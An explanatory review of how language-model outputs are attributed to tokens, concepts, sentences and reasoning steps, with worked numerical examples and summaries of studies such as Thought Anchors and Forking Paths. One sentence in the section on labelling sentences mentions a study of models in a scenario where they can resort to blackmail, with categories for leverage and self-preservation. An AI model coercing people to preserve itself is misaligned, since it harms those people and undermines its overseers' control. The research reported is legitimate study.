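# Explaining language models by concepts, sentences and reasoning steps instead of single tokens

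## What token-level explanations do and where they fall short

Attribution methods explain a language model's output by scoring how much each part of the text that led to it influenced it. Most of them score tokens, the words or word fragments that a model reads and writes. Token scores work well enough for a short input and a one-word output. For prompts of many pages, answers of several paragraphs and reasoning thousands of tokens long, researchers have proposed scoring concepts, sentences, passages and reasoning steps instead. The size of the units scored is called the granularity of the explanation.

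Given a sequence of tokens, a language model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A sampling procedure picks one and appends it to the sequence, and the model repeats the computation on the longer sequence. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, treat this as a series of classification problems in which the classes are the tokens in the vocabulary and the input grows by one token per step. Any attribution method for classifiers can therefore explain a single generated token. Many current models also write a reasoning trace (or chain of thought) before the final answer. They generate the trace in the same way, so every token of the answer depends on the trace as well as on the prompt.

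An attribution always refers to a stated output. *Usable XAI* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) defines the attribution for a prompt of N words as N numbers. The sign of each number shows whether the word raised or lowered the model's confidence in that output, and the size shows by how much. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) reports that people often read such scores causally, expecting a change to a high-scored token to alter the model's behaviour more than a change to a low-scored one. Faithfulness is how well the scores predict what the model does when the scored units are changed. A common test deletes tokens in order, starting with the highest-scored, and records how fast the probability of the original output falls.

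### Ways to compute a token score

The simplest method is leave-one-out ablation. Ablation means removing, masking or replacing a unit to see what changes. Suppose a model labels the text "not very good" as negative with probability 0.90 (these numbers are invented). Without "not", the probability drops to 0.05, so "not" scores 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. Without "good", it drops to 0.60, so "good" scores 0.30. Without "very", it rises to 0.93, so "very" scores −0.03, which means it slightly lowers the probability of the label. The method needs one extra run of the model per token.

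Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, account for words acting together. The Shapley value of a token is its average effect over all the orders in which the tokens could enter the text. Suppose the same model gives "negative" a probability of 0.50 on an empty text, 0.65 on "not", 0.50 on "very", 0.10 on "good" and 0.60 on "not very", with the other combinations as above. "Good" raises the probability by 0.30 when it enters last and lowers it by 0.40 when it enters first. Over all six orders, "not" averages 0.49, "very" −0.03 and "good" −0.06, and the three add up to 0.40, exactly the gap between the full text and the empty one. "Good" is therefore weak evidence against a negative label by its Shapley value, although leave-one-out counted it as evidence for one. Calculating exact Shapley values requires running the model on all 2 to the power of N combinations of tokens.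 SHAP, a widely used method, tries only a sample of them and fits a surrogate model, a linear formula that predicts the model's response from the tokens present. Even so, *TracLLM* (2025) describes Shapley-type methods on long contexts as less accurate than they should be, very computationally demanding, or both.

Instead of removing tokens, gradient methods compute how steeply the probability of the output changes with a token's embedding, the vector that represents the token inside the model. One forward and one backward pass cover all input tokens, though a response of M words takes M backward passes. Because a gradient describes very small changes and deleting a word is a large one, Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a neutral baseline to the real input, which takes many more passes. Researchers are still improving these methods. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu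 and colleagues (2026) report that two of their variants beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset.

Attention weights are the easiest token-level explanation to obtain, because the model computes them anyway. At each layer, a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, updates a token by mixing in information from earlier tokens, and the weights are the proportions of each token in the mix. They are poor evidence of a token's importance. On a standard set of web text, *From Attention to Activation* (2024) found that the first token of the sequence, whatever it was, received 52% of all attention. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that this "attention sink" keeps the model from mixing its tokens too much. If they are right, much of the attention weight serves to limit mixing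 and has little to do with what the text means.

### Measuring a change in the output

The examples so far used the probability of a single label, but for longer outputs researchers usually use log probability. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, and this soon becomes too small to compute with reliably. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 have a joint probability of 0.36 and a log probability of about −1.02 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

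Sometimes the interest lies in the whole range of answers a model might give. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) · ln( P(a) / Q(a) ), summed over the possible answers a.

Suppose a model assigns "yes" and "no" probabilities of 0.5 each, and after one more sentence of reasoning assigns them 0.9 and 0.1. With the later distribution as P and the earlier one as Q, the KL divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. Identical distributions have a divergence of zero. Swapping P and Q gives 0.51 nats, so a KL figure means little unless the reader knows which distribution is P.

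### The case against tokens as units

The most familiar complaint about token scores is that they highlight uninformative words. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2025) object in *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* that token methods often focus on function words such as "the" and "is", and they score concepts in the prompt instead. *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* (2022) had already noted that some explainers of text classifiers picked out stopwords and punctuation. Wu and colleagues point out a further problem with generated text. The scores behind an output word like "the" are often far larger than those behind a noun or verb, so a plain average over the response gives too much weight to the least informative output words unless the scores are normalised first.

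It is unclear how general this problem is. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) found the opposite pattern on the input side, with function words scoring near the bottom in all three models it examined. A high score on a function word is also not necessarily wrong. When *LLM-Microscope* (2025) removed stopwords and punctuation from test questions, performance fell consistently, which suggests that models store context in these tokens. A high score on a comma may therefore describe the model accurately even if it doesn't help the reader, so the complaint is stronger as a criticism of readability than of faithfulness.

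Removing single words also damages the text. "The patient did not respond" is ungrammatical without "did", so a change in the model's output may reflect the broken grammar as well as the lost meaning. Amara and colleagues argue that such gaps make generation erratic. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) offers some support. Deleting function words hurt language models more than masking them in place, so part of the harm came from the missing position. However, the damage may not show in every measurement. Amara and colleagues replaced removed words with ellipses in their own faithfulness test, citing earlier work that found no significant difference between deletion, default tokens and random words. Redundancy causes a separate problem. If a prompt names a city twice, removing either mention barely changes the output, so leave-one-out scores both near zero even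 though the answer depends on the city. Larger units reduce this problem only when both mentions fall inside the same unit.

A reader wants to know why the model recommended one treatment over another, but a classical token method explains each output token separately, including articles and commas. Adding up these explanations treats every output token as equally important. It also ties the explanation to one wording. Wu and colleagues give the example of a model that can call a review positive or say that the audience thinks the movie is great. If a change to the prompt moves the model from one phrasing to the other, the log probability of the original response falls and the changed prompt word gets a high score, although the verdict is the same.

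Token-level explanations are even less adequate for reasoning models, because these models work from their own earlier output. If a prompt lists prices and the reasoning trace ends with "the total is 42", the model can take the answer "42" straight from the last line of the trace. The prices then have little direct influence on the answer, even though they determined it. Walker and Ewetz show that most methods discard the scores on generated tokens and sum only the direct effects of the prompt. These methods therefore miss the influence that passed through the trace.

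Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*. They gave Qwen-3 8B, an open-weight model, a retrieval task with several key facts scattered through a long text. They then traced its correct answers back with a relevance-propagation method, which passes the output's score backwards through the layers. Reasoning tokens received about 80% of the total score, and more than 90% as the traces grew longer. The share of relevant prompt tokens that ranked in the top tenth fell from 26% to below 10%. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes the same effect in models that reason about images, where the intermediate text receives most of the credit and the visual evidence receives little.

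Token methods have since answered part of this. Pan and colleagues' FlashTrace treats a whole span of output as one target, then runs a second pass from the important reasoning tokens back to the prompt. It took under 20 seconds on a span of 5,000 tokens, while the fastest rival took more than 38 minutes. Integrated Gradients can take over ten hours. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) goes further in explaining the whole answer. It runs the model twice on the same stored response, once with the real prompt and once with blank markers in place of the tokens under study, and divides the difference in the response's log probability among those tokens. Each share can be positive or negative, and the shares add up to the measured difference, so they can also be summed over a sentence or a passage. On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace did best on 10 of 13 tasks in one standard deletion test, while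 FlashTrace was ahead on the three tasks that require several keys at once.

Token methods therefore no longer have to explain each output token separately, and they can handle long traces. These two methods still depend on exact wording, however, because both explain one fixed string of text. Tokens are also too coarse to explain some failures. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined wrong answers on realistic benchmarks and could not account for many of the mathematical ones, even with a graph of the model's internal states. It suggests that numerical errors often need an analysis of single neurons. Moving from tokens to sentences will not help with such errors.

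### The number of scores

A faster algorithm does not reduce the number of scores that somebody has to look at. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, a study of which sentences in a trace steer the rest, collected 20 reasoning traces on hard mathematics problems. The traces averaged 144.2 sentences and 4,208 tokens, or about 29 tokens per sentence. To map which part of a trace influences which later part, one needs a score for every ordered pair of an earlier and a later unit. With n units there are n(n − 1)/2 such pairs:

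| Unit | Units per trace | Pairs to score |
|---|---|---|
| Token | 4,208 | about 8.9 million |
| Sentence | 144 | about 10,300 |

The sentence map is about 860 times smaller than the token map. Its ten thousand scores are still too many to read one by one, but a person can find the few strong links in a grid of 144 rows and columns. Using sentences also makes more experiments feasible. Sampling a hundred fresh continuations of the trace for every unit takes some 14,400 continuations with sentences and more than 420,000 with tokens.

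### Early proposals for larger units

Researchers were explaining text classifiers with units larger than tokens before reasoning models existed. They had tried several by 2021, when *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues) argued for using sentences. The earlier methods it lists include anchors, which are short rules such as "not good" that override the other features, and explanations built from substrings or phrases of several words. The paper objects that a list of scored words strips away context, repeats synonyms and scatters highlights across the page.

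They expected three gains from sentences. First, a highlighted sentence is easier to read because it carries its own context. Second, sentences require less computation. A review of 200 tokens in ten sentences has about 10^60 possible combinations of tokens but only 1,024 of sentences, few enough to try them all. Third, the scores should be more stable. SHAP samples combinations at random, so two runs on the same text can rank different tokens highest, and with fewer units the same number of samples covers far more of the possibilities. Later work on generated text uses much of the same reasoning. Walker and Ewetz, for instance, define their method for tokens but run it on sentences to save computation. None of these gains makes an explanation faithful, because a sentence score can be easy to read, quick to compute and the same on every run, and still give a wrong prediction of what the model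 does when the sentence is removed.

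## Choosing the unit and cutting the text into pieces

Anyone using an attribution method has to choose the units before computing scores. The method gives each unit a single number, so it cannot show which part of a unit mattered or that the unit contains two unrelated things. Where the text is cut also matters, because two common rules for finding sentences can split the same text differently.

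### Words and phrases

A word consists of one or more tokens. A tokenizer might split "unfaithful" into "un", "faith" and "ful", and a word score merges the three. This spares the reader some meaningless fragments but does nothing about function words, broken grammar or the number of scores. Chinese and Japanese do not put spaces between words, so finding the words in those languages takes special software.

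A phrase is a run of neighbouring words that belong together grammatically, such as "not very good". The invented classifier from the previous section gave the label "negative" a probability of 0.90 on this text and 0.50 on an empty one, so the phrase scores 0.40 as a single unit. Scoring the whole phrase avoids having to decide whether "good" counted for or against the label, but it also hides that "not" contributed most to the score. Phrases can also contain shorter phrases, so someone has to choose which level to score. For example, "a stone in the left kidney" contains "the left kidney".

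### Three meanings of "concept"

Researchers use the word "concept" for three different units. Suppose a prompt reads "The patient is 61 and smokes. Which treatment do you recommend?"

A prompt concept is a word or attribute in the input that carries meaning, here the patient's age or smoking. Amara and colleagues score these concepts, which suit the questions people ask about a recommendation, such as whether the patient's age affected it. However, somebody has to list the concepts, and any word left off the list gets no score. If the list contains only content words, the explanation omits the effect of words like "not" or "unless".

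An internal concept is a pattern in the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer, that researchers have labelled with a human-readable meaning. While the model processes this prompt, a pattern labelled "heart disease" might become active even though the prompt never mentions the heart. Internal concepts can therefore capture something the text doesn't state. They have a layer and a token position rather than a beginning and an end, so rules for cutting text don't apply to them. Finding them requires access to the model's internals, and their labels are interpretations that may be wrong.

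The third meaning comes from Large Concept Models, which researchers at Meta proposed in December 2024. These models predict the next sentence instead of the next token. An encoder turns each sentence into a vector, the model predicts the next sentence's vector, and a decoder turns that vector back into words. The researchers think of a concept as an idea that does not depend on any particular language, and assume for practical purposes that one sentence expresses one concept. "The patient is 61 and smokes" is then a single concept, although it contains two prompt concepts. People who score sentences make much the same assumption. But building a model that works sentence by sentence does not show that an ordinary model's computation divides at sentence boundaries.

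### Sentences, reasoning steps and paragraphs

A reasoning step is a part of a reasoning trace that does one thing, such as recalling a formula or correcting an error. Its boundaries depend on meaning, which is hard to compute, so most researchers instead split the trace into units that software can find, usually sentences or paragraphs (blocks of text separated by blank lines).

In a post about their paper *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan and Macar argue for using sentences as the unit because a text usually has 10 to 30 times fewer sentences than tokens, and one sentence often puts forward a single proposition. In the paper, Bogdan and colleagues add that sentences are more coherent than tokens and less likely than paragraphs to combine several reasoning steps.

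Splitting a text into sentences clearly leaves fewer units to analyze than splitting it into tokens, but Bogdan and Macar present the claim about propositions as a conjecture. When a reader asked for evidence, they mentioned results in which attention patterns were more alike within a sentence than between sentences, but they had no formal test to report. Their own data include exceptions, such as an item numbered as a single sentence that lists three subtotals and then adds them up to 187. They call sentences a reasonable starting point and expect that better ways of dividing a trace may follow.

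### Rules for cutting a trace

The simplest rule is to cut the text after every full stop, question mark or exclamation mark followed by a space or line break. It takes one line of code, but it wrongly cuts after some abbreviations and misses the break after formulas that end without punctuation.

A sentence tokenizer handles abbreviations better, and researchers often combine it with a cut at every line break. *Sentences*, a Python package on PyPI made for analyses in the style of *Thought Anchors*, keeps "Dr. Fu" in one piece and returns the range of tokens that each sentence covers. Researchers need these ranges to remove exactly the sentence's tokens in an ablation. Another PyPI package, wtpsplit, uses a trained model to find sentence boundaries and can separate two sentences with no full stop between them.

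Cutting only at double line breaks gives paragraphs. This works well on traces where the model leaves a blank line between stages of its work, but the size of the units depends on how the model formats its output. A second language model can also read the trace and mark the steps. This comes closest to dividing by meaning, but it takes more compute, may give different boundaries on a second run, and can reword the text so that the segments no longer match the original tokens. Bogdan and colleagues note that sentences often coincide with the steps that a language model extracts.

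The following invented trace shows how much the rule matters:

```
A ticket costs $12.50 and Dr. Lee buys 4. So the total is 4 × 12.50 = 50.

Wait, there is a 10% discount
50 × 0.9 = 45

Does it apply to every ticket? Yes. The answer is 45.
```

| Rule | Pieces | Piece that contains the discount |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal punctuation | 6 | "Wait, there is a 10% discount 50 × 0.9 = 45 Does it apply to every ticket?" |
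| Sentence tokenizer plus line breaks | 7 | "Wait, there is a 10% discount" |
| Double line breaks | 3 | "Wait, there is a 10% discount 50 × 0.9 = 45" |

The two rules produce six and seven pieces but agree on only three: "So the total is 4 × 12.50 = 50.", "Yes." and "The answer is 45." Splitting at terminal punctuation breaks the first sentence after "Dr." and joins the correction, the calculation and a question into one unit. A high score for that unit wouldn't show which of the three mattered. The tokenizer with line breaks isolates the correction, which changes the answer from 50 to 45. It also makes "Yes." a unit, although "Yes." means nothing without the question before it. Two studies that both report "sentence-level" scores may therefore have scored different units, so a careful report states its splitting rule.

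### Labelling sentences by what they do

After splitting a trace into sentences, researchers can sort them by function and ask whether, for example, planning matters more than arithmetic. Bogdan and colleagues use eight categories adapted from earlier work on reasoning models. The invented examples below continue the ticket problem.

| Category | What the sentence does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Problem setup | Parses or rephrases the problem | "I need the price of four tickets." |
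| Plan generation | States or chooses a plan | "I'll work out the full price first." |
| Fact retrieval | Recalls a fact, formula or detail without calculating | "A 10% discount means paying 90%." |
| Active computation | Calculates or manipulates expressions | "50 × 0.9 = 45" |
| Uncertainty management | Expresses doubt, re-evaluates or backtracks | "Wait, there is a discount." |
| Result consolidation | Gathers or summarises intermediate results | "So the full price is 50 and the reduced price is 45." |
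| Self-checking | Verifies an earlier step | "Check: 45 ÷ 4 = 11.25, which is 90% of 12.50." |
| Final answer emission | States the final answer | "The answer is 45." |

OpenAI's GPT-4o assigned the labels. The prompt contained the problem, the whole trace in numbered sentences and a definition of each function tag. For each sentence, GPT-4o had to return one or more tags and a list of the earlier sentences that the sentence depends on. A ninth tag, "unknown", was for sentences that fit none of the other eight. In the 20 traces, active computation accounted for 32.7% of sentences, fact retrieval for 20.1%, plan generation for 15.5% and uncertainty management for 14.0%. Problem setup accounted for 2.4% (roughly 70 sentences) and final answers for 0.7% (roughly 20), so averages for these two tags rest on little data.

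The categories can overlap. For example, "Check: 45 ÷ 4 = 11.25" is both a calculation and a check. To test the labels, Bogdan and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict a sentence's category from the reasoning model's last-layer activations. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.71, where macro-F1 is a score combining precision and recall, averaged over the categories, and 1 is perfect. They put all sentences from a trace in either the training data or the test data, but the classifier could still have trained on the other trace for the same problem. The result suggests that the labels correspond to something the activations encode. However, a word like "Wait" may be enough to identify a category, and the classifier was scored against GPT-4o's labels, which could be wrong.

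The categories are also specific to mathematics. *Thought Branches* (2025), which studies models in a scenario where they can resort to blackmail, needed a different set: situation assessment, urgency and time, leverage identification, plan generation, self-preservation and action execution. Only plan generation appears in both lists. The finding that planning and backtracking sentences shift the final answer most in mathematics therefore cannot be assumed to hold for other tasks.

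### Single tokens that change the outcome

The main objection to using sentences as the unit is that a model chooses one token at a time, and a single choice can decide the answer. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) tested this on GPT-3.5 in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. They took 30 questions from each of seven tasks and had the model write one answer to each question. At every token of that answer, they sampled 30 continuations from each alternative token that the model gave a probability of at least 5%. A second model extracted the final answer from each continuation. Analysing one answer took about a million tokens.

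The result is a distribution of final answers at every position t:

o(t) = Σ p(w) · o(t, w), summed over the possible tokens w,

where p(w) is the probability of token w at that position and o(t, w) is the distribution of final answers if w stands there. Suppose the next token is "9" with probability 0.6 or "8" with probability 0.4, and that these lead to answer A in 90% and 10% of continuations. Before the choice, A has a probability of 0.6 · 0.9 + 0.4 · 0.1 = 0.58. Once the model has written "9", it has a probability of 0.90. Bigelow and colleagues call a token with such an effect a forking token.

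In one example, the question concerned an American actress born on a certain date. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely one until the 34th token, where the model wrote "Mia". After that, nearly all continuations answered Mia Sara, who was born in a different year. Other forks had no such obvious cause. In a word problem about electricity, the answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by".

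Forks are much more common on some tasks than on others. A statistical test for abrupt changes found at least one in 63% of answers on a task of joining the last letters of names, 43% on MMLU (a set of exam questions), 27% to 32% on two mathematics sets and a set of multi-step factual questions, 7% on story writing and 0% on a simple coin-flip puzzle. The study tested only one model, which predates today's reasoning models.

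In *Critical Tokens Matter*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024) took 100 incorrect traces by Llama-3-8B from each of two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and MATH, and drew 64 rollouts from every token. They defined the critical token as the first one from which no rollout reached the right answer and after which the success rate stayed below 5%. All 100 MATH traces had one, as did 99 of the 100 from GSM8K. This is partly to be expected, because a trace that ends in a wrong answer has to lose its chance of a right one at some point.

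The replacement experiment is stronger evidence. When Lin and colleagues blocked the critical token so that the model had to choose another at the same position, about 30% of single attempts succeeded, and more than 90% of problems had at least one success in 64 attempts. In one case, replacing the critical token "owed" with "paid" made a correct answer much more likely. *Finding the Cracks* (2026), which uses paraphrases of the question to locate critical tokens, found that replacing them improved accuracy much more than replacing random tokens.

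In 65% of GSM8K traces and 87% of MATH traces, the critical token was not the one human annotators had marked as the error, so a person reading the trace would often look in the wrong place. In GSM8K, 33 of the 100 critical tokens were function words or punctuation marks. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses "critical token" differently, for a token in a correct answer where every likely alternative leads to a wrong answer.

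Lin and colleagues' definition marks the point where success has already fallen to zero. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, looked for the fall itself. They drew 64 rollouts from every token of 1,610 mathematics traces by seven small open models, and counted a token as a cliff if the success rate dropped by more than

0.1 + 1.645 · √( p(1 − p)/64 + q(1 − q)/64 ),

where p and q are the estimated success rates before and after the token. The square root allows for sampling error. They found 709 cliffs in 358 traces. When Llama-3.1-8B restarted just before the first cliff in its wrong answers on GSM1K, a set of school-level problems, it succeeded 60% of the time. Restarting just after the cliff, it succeeded 23% of the time.

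But some of these cliffs are probably not real. The formula for o(t) makes the success rate before a token the average of the rates after each possible token. If the model was 99% certain to write the token, the true rate can fall by at most 1 percentage point. Yet Ko and colleagues class 22% of Llama-3.1-8B's cliffs and 48% of Qwen3-8B's as near-certain tokens. Their apparent drops are most likely sampling error, which will sometimes exceed the threshold when a test runs at hundreds of positions per trace. Fresh rollouts also suggest that some drops were overestimated. Around Qwen3-8B's first cliffs on the MATH500 benchmark, success fell only from 45% to 34%, although a token needed a drop of at least 18 points to qualify as a cliff.

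Training experiments also suggest that a small share of tokens has most of the influence on the answer. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), reinforcement learning on only the 20% of tokens where the model was most uncertain worked as well as training on all of them, and sometimes better. But an uncertain token doesn't necessarily influence the answer, because the model's probability may be split between two synonyms.

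### What a sentence score keeps of a fork

Defenders of sentences can reply that a fork is still visible when the unit is larger than a token. If one token lowers the chance of a correct answer from 70% to 30% and the chance stays low, the sentence containing it shows the same fall. The reader learns which sentence to examine but not which word in it made the difference. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) found that 83% of forking points on a set of competition problems came in the middle of a key reasoning step or right after one, so the surrounding step is often a sensible place to look.

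*Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) shows that estimates near forks become less precise when measurements are spaced further apart. An AI agent carried out the research and wrote the first draft under human direction. The study drew 200 continuations from each measured position on 100 multiple-choice questions and found that most of the jitter in earlier curves was sampling noise. With enough samples, the curves became smooth except at a few forks. The study then measured only every few tokens, with 30 samples each, and compared the estimates near forks with the full curve, using a distance from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). The error was 0.067 with a measurement every 4 tokens and 0.159 with one every 16. It levelled off near 0.16 at 32 to 64 tokens, about the length of a sentence or two. Joining distant measurements with a straight line turns a sudden jump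 into a gradual slope, which still shows the change but not where it happened.

The reply fails when the model recovers within the unit. In one trace that Ko and colleagues describe, the chance of success fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and later from 0.44 to 0.16 at another. It then rose to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and began to correct its arithmetic. A single unit covering the whole stretch would show a gain. Ko and colleagues also cut their traces into fixed-length chunks and compared only the success rates at the two ends of each chunk. Chunks of 4 tokens caught 40.7% of the cliffs and chunks of 32 caught 34.5%. These figures probably overstate the loss, because a cliff that was only noise should not be expected to reappear in a larger unit. The chunks also don't line up with sentence boundaries.

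A sentence score can also mislead when the rest of the trace depends on a word with little content. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports that some reasoning models produce traces of very different structure, length and accuracy depending on whether the first token is "Okay," or "Let". If an explanation gives the first sentence a high score, readers may attribute the effect to the sentence's content when the opening word may be the cause.

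Bogdan and Macar suspect that reasoning models behave differently from the older model in the forking study, because these models write much longer traces and often go back to correct mistakes. Ko and colleagues' data offer some support, even though they ran the Qwen models without the separate thinking mode. About a third of the traces with a cliff still reached the right answer, and the share rose from 28% for the smallest Qwen model to 52% for the largest.

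One could combine sentence-level and token-level analysis by scoring every sentence, then resampling token by token within the five that score highest. For an average trace from *Thought Anchors*, with 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, this takes about 290 starting points instead of 4,208. It still misses any fork whose effect vanishes by the end of its sentence.

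## Combining token scores into scores for larger units

Scoring the tokens and then combining the scores within each sentence takes the least compute of any way to explain an output by sentences. This is especially convenient with gradient methods, because one backward pass gives a score for every input token. But the ranking of the sentences depends on the rule for combining the scores, and a combined score can differ greatly from the effect of removing the whole sentence.

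### Sums, averages and maxima

*TokenShapley* (2025), a method that traces a response to tokens in its context, scores a context sentence by summing the Shapley values of all its tokens for all the tokens in the response. Summing preserves the total of the token scores. For example, *DePass* (2025) computes token scores that add up exactly to the output's logit, the raw score a model gives a token before converting it to a probability. Adding the scores of "Catal" and "onia" gives a score for "Catalonia", and the word scores still add up to the logit.

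Other researchers average. Walker and Ewetz, whose attribution graph traces influence through the reasoning, start from a table T in which T(s, t) is the influence of token s on a later token t. To get the influence of sentence i on sentence j, they average the block of the table where the two sentences meet:

B(i, j) = Σ T(s, t) / (nᵢ · nⱼ), summed over the tokens s in sentence i and t in sentence j,

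where nᵢ and nⱼ are the numbers of tokens in the two sentences. If sentence i has two tokens, sentence j has three and the six scores in the block add up to 0.6, the sentence score is 0.1.

*Learning to Explain* (2026) gives each word the maximum score among its tokens. It compares these scores with words that people highlighted, and taking the maximum keeps a word from scoring higher only because the tokenizer split it into more pieces. *Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens* (2025) uses a fourth rule, which counts tokens. It credits a document for a statement if the document's contribution exceeds a threshold on enough of the statement's tokens. The reader gets a yes or no for each document, which is easier to use than a list of decimals.

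The following invented scores show how much the choice matters:

| Sentence | Token scores | Sum | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (5 tokens) | one of 0.30, four of 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.068 | 0.30 |
| B (40 tokens) | forty of 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.020 | 0.02 |
| C (40 tokens) | one of 0.40, the rest 0 | 0.40 | 0.010 | 0.40 |

Each rule puts a different sentence first. Sums favour long sentences because many tiny scores add up. Averages favour short ones, and averaging ranks sentence C last although it contains the most influential token. The maximum uses only the highest-scoring token. It also favours long sentences when the scores are noisy, because more tokens give more chances of an accidental high score. If the scores were just normally distributed noise, the highest of 5 would on average lie about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 40 about 2.2.

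Averaging token scores can hide nearly all the evidence. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found this in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* when attributing answers to training documents instead of parts of a prompt. They fine-tuned a model on invented facts, ranked documents with a gradient method, and checked how many of the documents stating a fact ranked at the top. In one setting, with 50 documents per fact and as many distracting documents, averaging over all tokens recovered 1% of the right documents, while averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens of each document recovered 30%.

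The token scores themselves were also flawed. With the usual training loss, a token that the model already predicts confidently has a gradient near zero, even if that token states the fact. After Yu and colleagues changed the loss to correct for this, the method recovered 35% of the documents when it used all tokens and 100% when it used only the top ten. This advantage did not carry over to an outside benchmark, where the researchers removed the highest-ranked documents, retrained the model and measured the drop in accuracy. Using only ten tokens changed that drop by at most six percentage points in either direction. Averaging is therefore most harmful when the evidence is in a few tokens, and someone explaining a real output doesn't know beforehand whether it is.

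### Why the combined score can differ from the effect of the unit

Suppose a prompt asks for a country's currency, and one sentence contains both "Tokyo" and "Japanese". The model gives "yen" a probability of 0.90 with both words, 0.88 if only one is missing and 0.20 if both are missing. (The numbers in this and the next two examples are invented.) Removing each word alone lowers the probability by 0.02, so the leave-one-out scores add up to 0.04. Removing both lowers it by 0.70, so the sum greatly understates the sentence's importance.

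Shapley values avoid this mistake. Whichever word is added first raises the probability by 0.68 and the other adds 0.02, so each word averages 0.35 and the two add up to 0.70. But if the words were in different sentences, each sentence would score 0.35, although removing either sentence alone would lower the probability by only 0.02.

Scores with opposite signs can also partly cancel when added, which can hide an important phrase. Suppose a classifier gives the label "positive" a probability of 0.60 on "not boring", 0.10 on "boring", 0.50 on "not" and 0.50 on an empty text. The Shapley value of "not" is 0.25 and that of "boring" is −0.15. Their sum, 0.10, is the correct effect of the whole phrase, but it is small enough that a reader might skip the phrase, even though deleting "not" would lower the probability by 0.50.

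Adding absolute values gives 0.40, which shows that the phrase contains influential words but overstates their combined effect fourfold. *XU-RS* (2026), a method for explaining a language model's uncertainty, ranks tokens by the absolute values of their scores and uses the signed sum to check that the scores match the measured difference in the output.

Even when no scores cancel, Shapley values depend on how the text is divided. Suppose the output is 1 if the words a, b and c are all present and 0 otherwise, with a and b in sentence 1 and c in sentence 2. Each word is added last in a third of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, and the word scores for sentence 1 add up to 2/3. If the sentences are the units, each is added last in half of the orders and scores 1/2. If sentence 1 contained nine necessary words instead of two, its word scores would add up to 9/10, but its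 score as a single unit would still be 1/2.

Both 2/3 and 1/2 are correct, because the two calculations divide the credit among different units. But neither equals the effect of removing sentence 1, which is 1. Leave-one-out scores do not add up to that effect either, since a and b score 1 each, for a total of 2. *TokenShapley* cites the linearity of Shapley values, which justifies adding up scores for different response tokens but does not guarantee that the scores of a sentence's tokens add up to the score the sentence would get as one unit.

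### Scoring phrases and interactions directly

Researchers working on text classifiers tried to solve these problems by scoring phrases directly. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020) describes two predecessors of its own method. Contextual decomposition (2018) calculated a phrase's contribution from the internal computations of an LSTM, a type of network common before transformers. ACD, a 2019 extension, used these scores to merge words into phrases and phrases into longer phrases.

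Chen and colleagues' method, HEDGE, needs only the model's outputs and works in the opposite direction. It starts with the whole text and repeatedly splits a span in two at the point where the two parts interact least. The interaction between two spans is

I = f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither),

where f is the probability of the predicted label. HEDGE averages this over versions of the text with different neighbouring spans present, replacing missing words with padding. In the examples above, "not" and "boring" have an interaction of 0.60 − 0.50 − 0.10 + 0.50 = 0.50, so they do more together than their separate effects suggest. "Tokyo" and "Japanese" have one of 0.90 − 0.88 − 0.88 + 0.20 = −0.66, and a negative value is a sign of redundancy. HEDGE's published rule picks the lowest signed value, so it would separate two redundant phrases before two unrelated ones.

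After each split, HEDGE runs the model on each new span alone and scores the span by the predicted label's lead over the next best label. For the negative review "a waste of good performance", "waste of good" scored highest, which shows that the model did not treat "good" as praise. BERT, a transformer, correctly labelled another review positive, and HEDGE found "not a bad" as a key phrase. An LSTM labelled the same review negative, and HEDGE showed that the LSTM had not linked "not" with "bad".

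The numerical evidence for HEDGE's phrase scores is weaker than these examples. Chen and colleagues deleted the 20% of words that each method scored highest, and HEDGE's choices lowered the probability most for all three models on both datasets. But this test used single words from the bottom of the hierarchy, so it is weak evidence about phrases. To test phrases, they scattered the words of the top phrase through the text. On the LSTM, this lowered the probability by 0.020 for HEDGE's phrases and 0.015 for ACD's on one dataset, and by 0.050 and 0.038 on the other. They also showed people 100 film reviews, each with its top phrase, and asked them to guess the LSTM's label from the phrase. People guessed correctly 89% of the time with HEDGE and 68% with ACD, but they reached 85% with LIME, which fits a linear surrogate to single words.

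HEDGE cannot group words that are not next to each other. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules* (2022) removed this restriction but requires about n² attribution scores for a text of n words. *PE* (2024) aims to build such hierarchies faster and argues that the earlier methods also do not account for syntax and meaning.

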